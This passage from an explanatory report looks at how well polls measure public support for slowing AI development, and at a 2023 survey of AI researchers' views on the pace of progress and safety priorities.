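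These polls are weaker evidence of whether people would accept a loss of their own. "Slower development" is vague, and nobody who chose it had to give anything up. Support for the carbon tax fell by 26 points when people read about more expensive heating and transport, even though they didn't have to pay anything either. Pollsters could ask a harder question about AI by including a specific loss, such as a pension fund that falls in value, a medical treatment that arrives two years late, or a local data centre that closes. Support for delay would probably fall, perhaps by a lot, though a majority as large as Gallup's could still be a majority after a 26-point drop.

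Poll questions about "rules" also don't specify how long a delay would last. Someone who agrees that development should be slower might accept a 60-day waiting period but reject a two-year halt. Opinion may also have shifted, since all the polls in the table predate the Hugging Face break-in and the public calls for pacing that followed.

### What AI researchers want

AI researchers were much more divided about speed than the public, at least when Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. Grace's team asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Roughly 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Yet about 70% said AI safety research should have higher priority. Many evidently wanted more safety work without a slowdown, which is what a no-slowdown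 promise offers.

The survey is old for a fast-moving field. Its respondents had published at leading AI conferences, and most did not work at the few companies that build frontier models. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter, or who told journalists about their doubts that November, are closer to the decisions, but they chose to speak up and may not be typical. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at the frontier companies would be more useful. It could describe a specific test result and ask how many weeks of delay they would support, then ask again after telling them the delay would reduce the value of their own shares.
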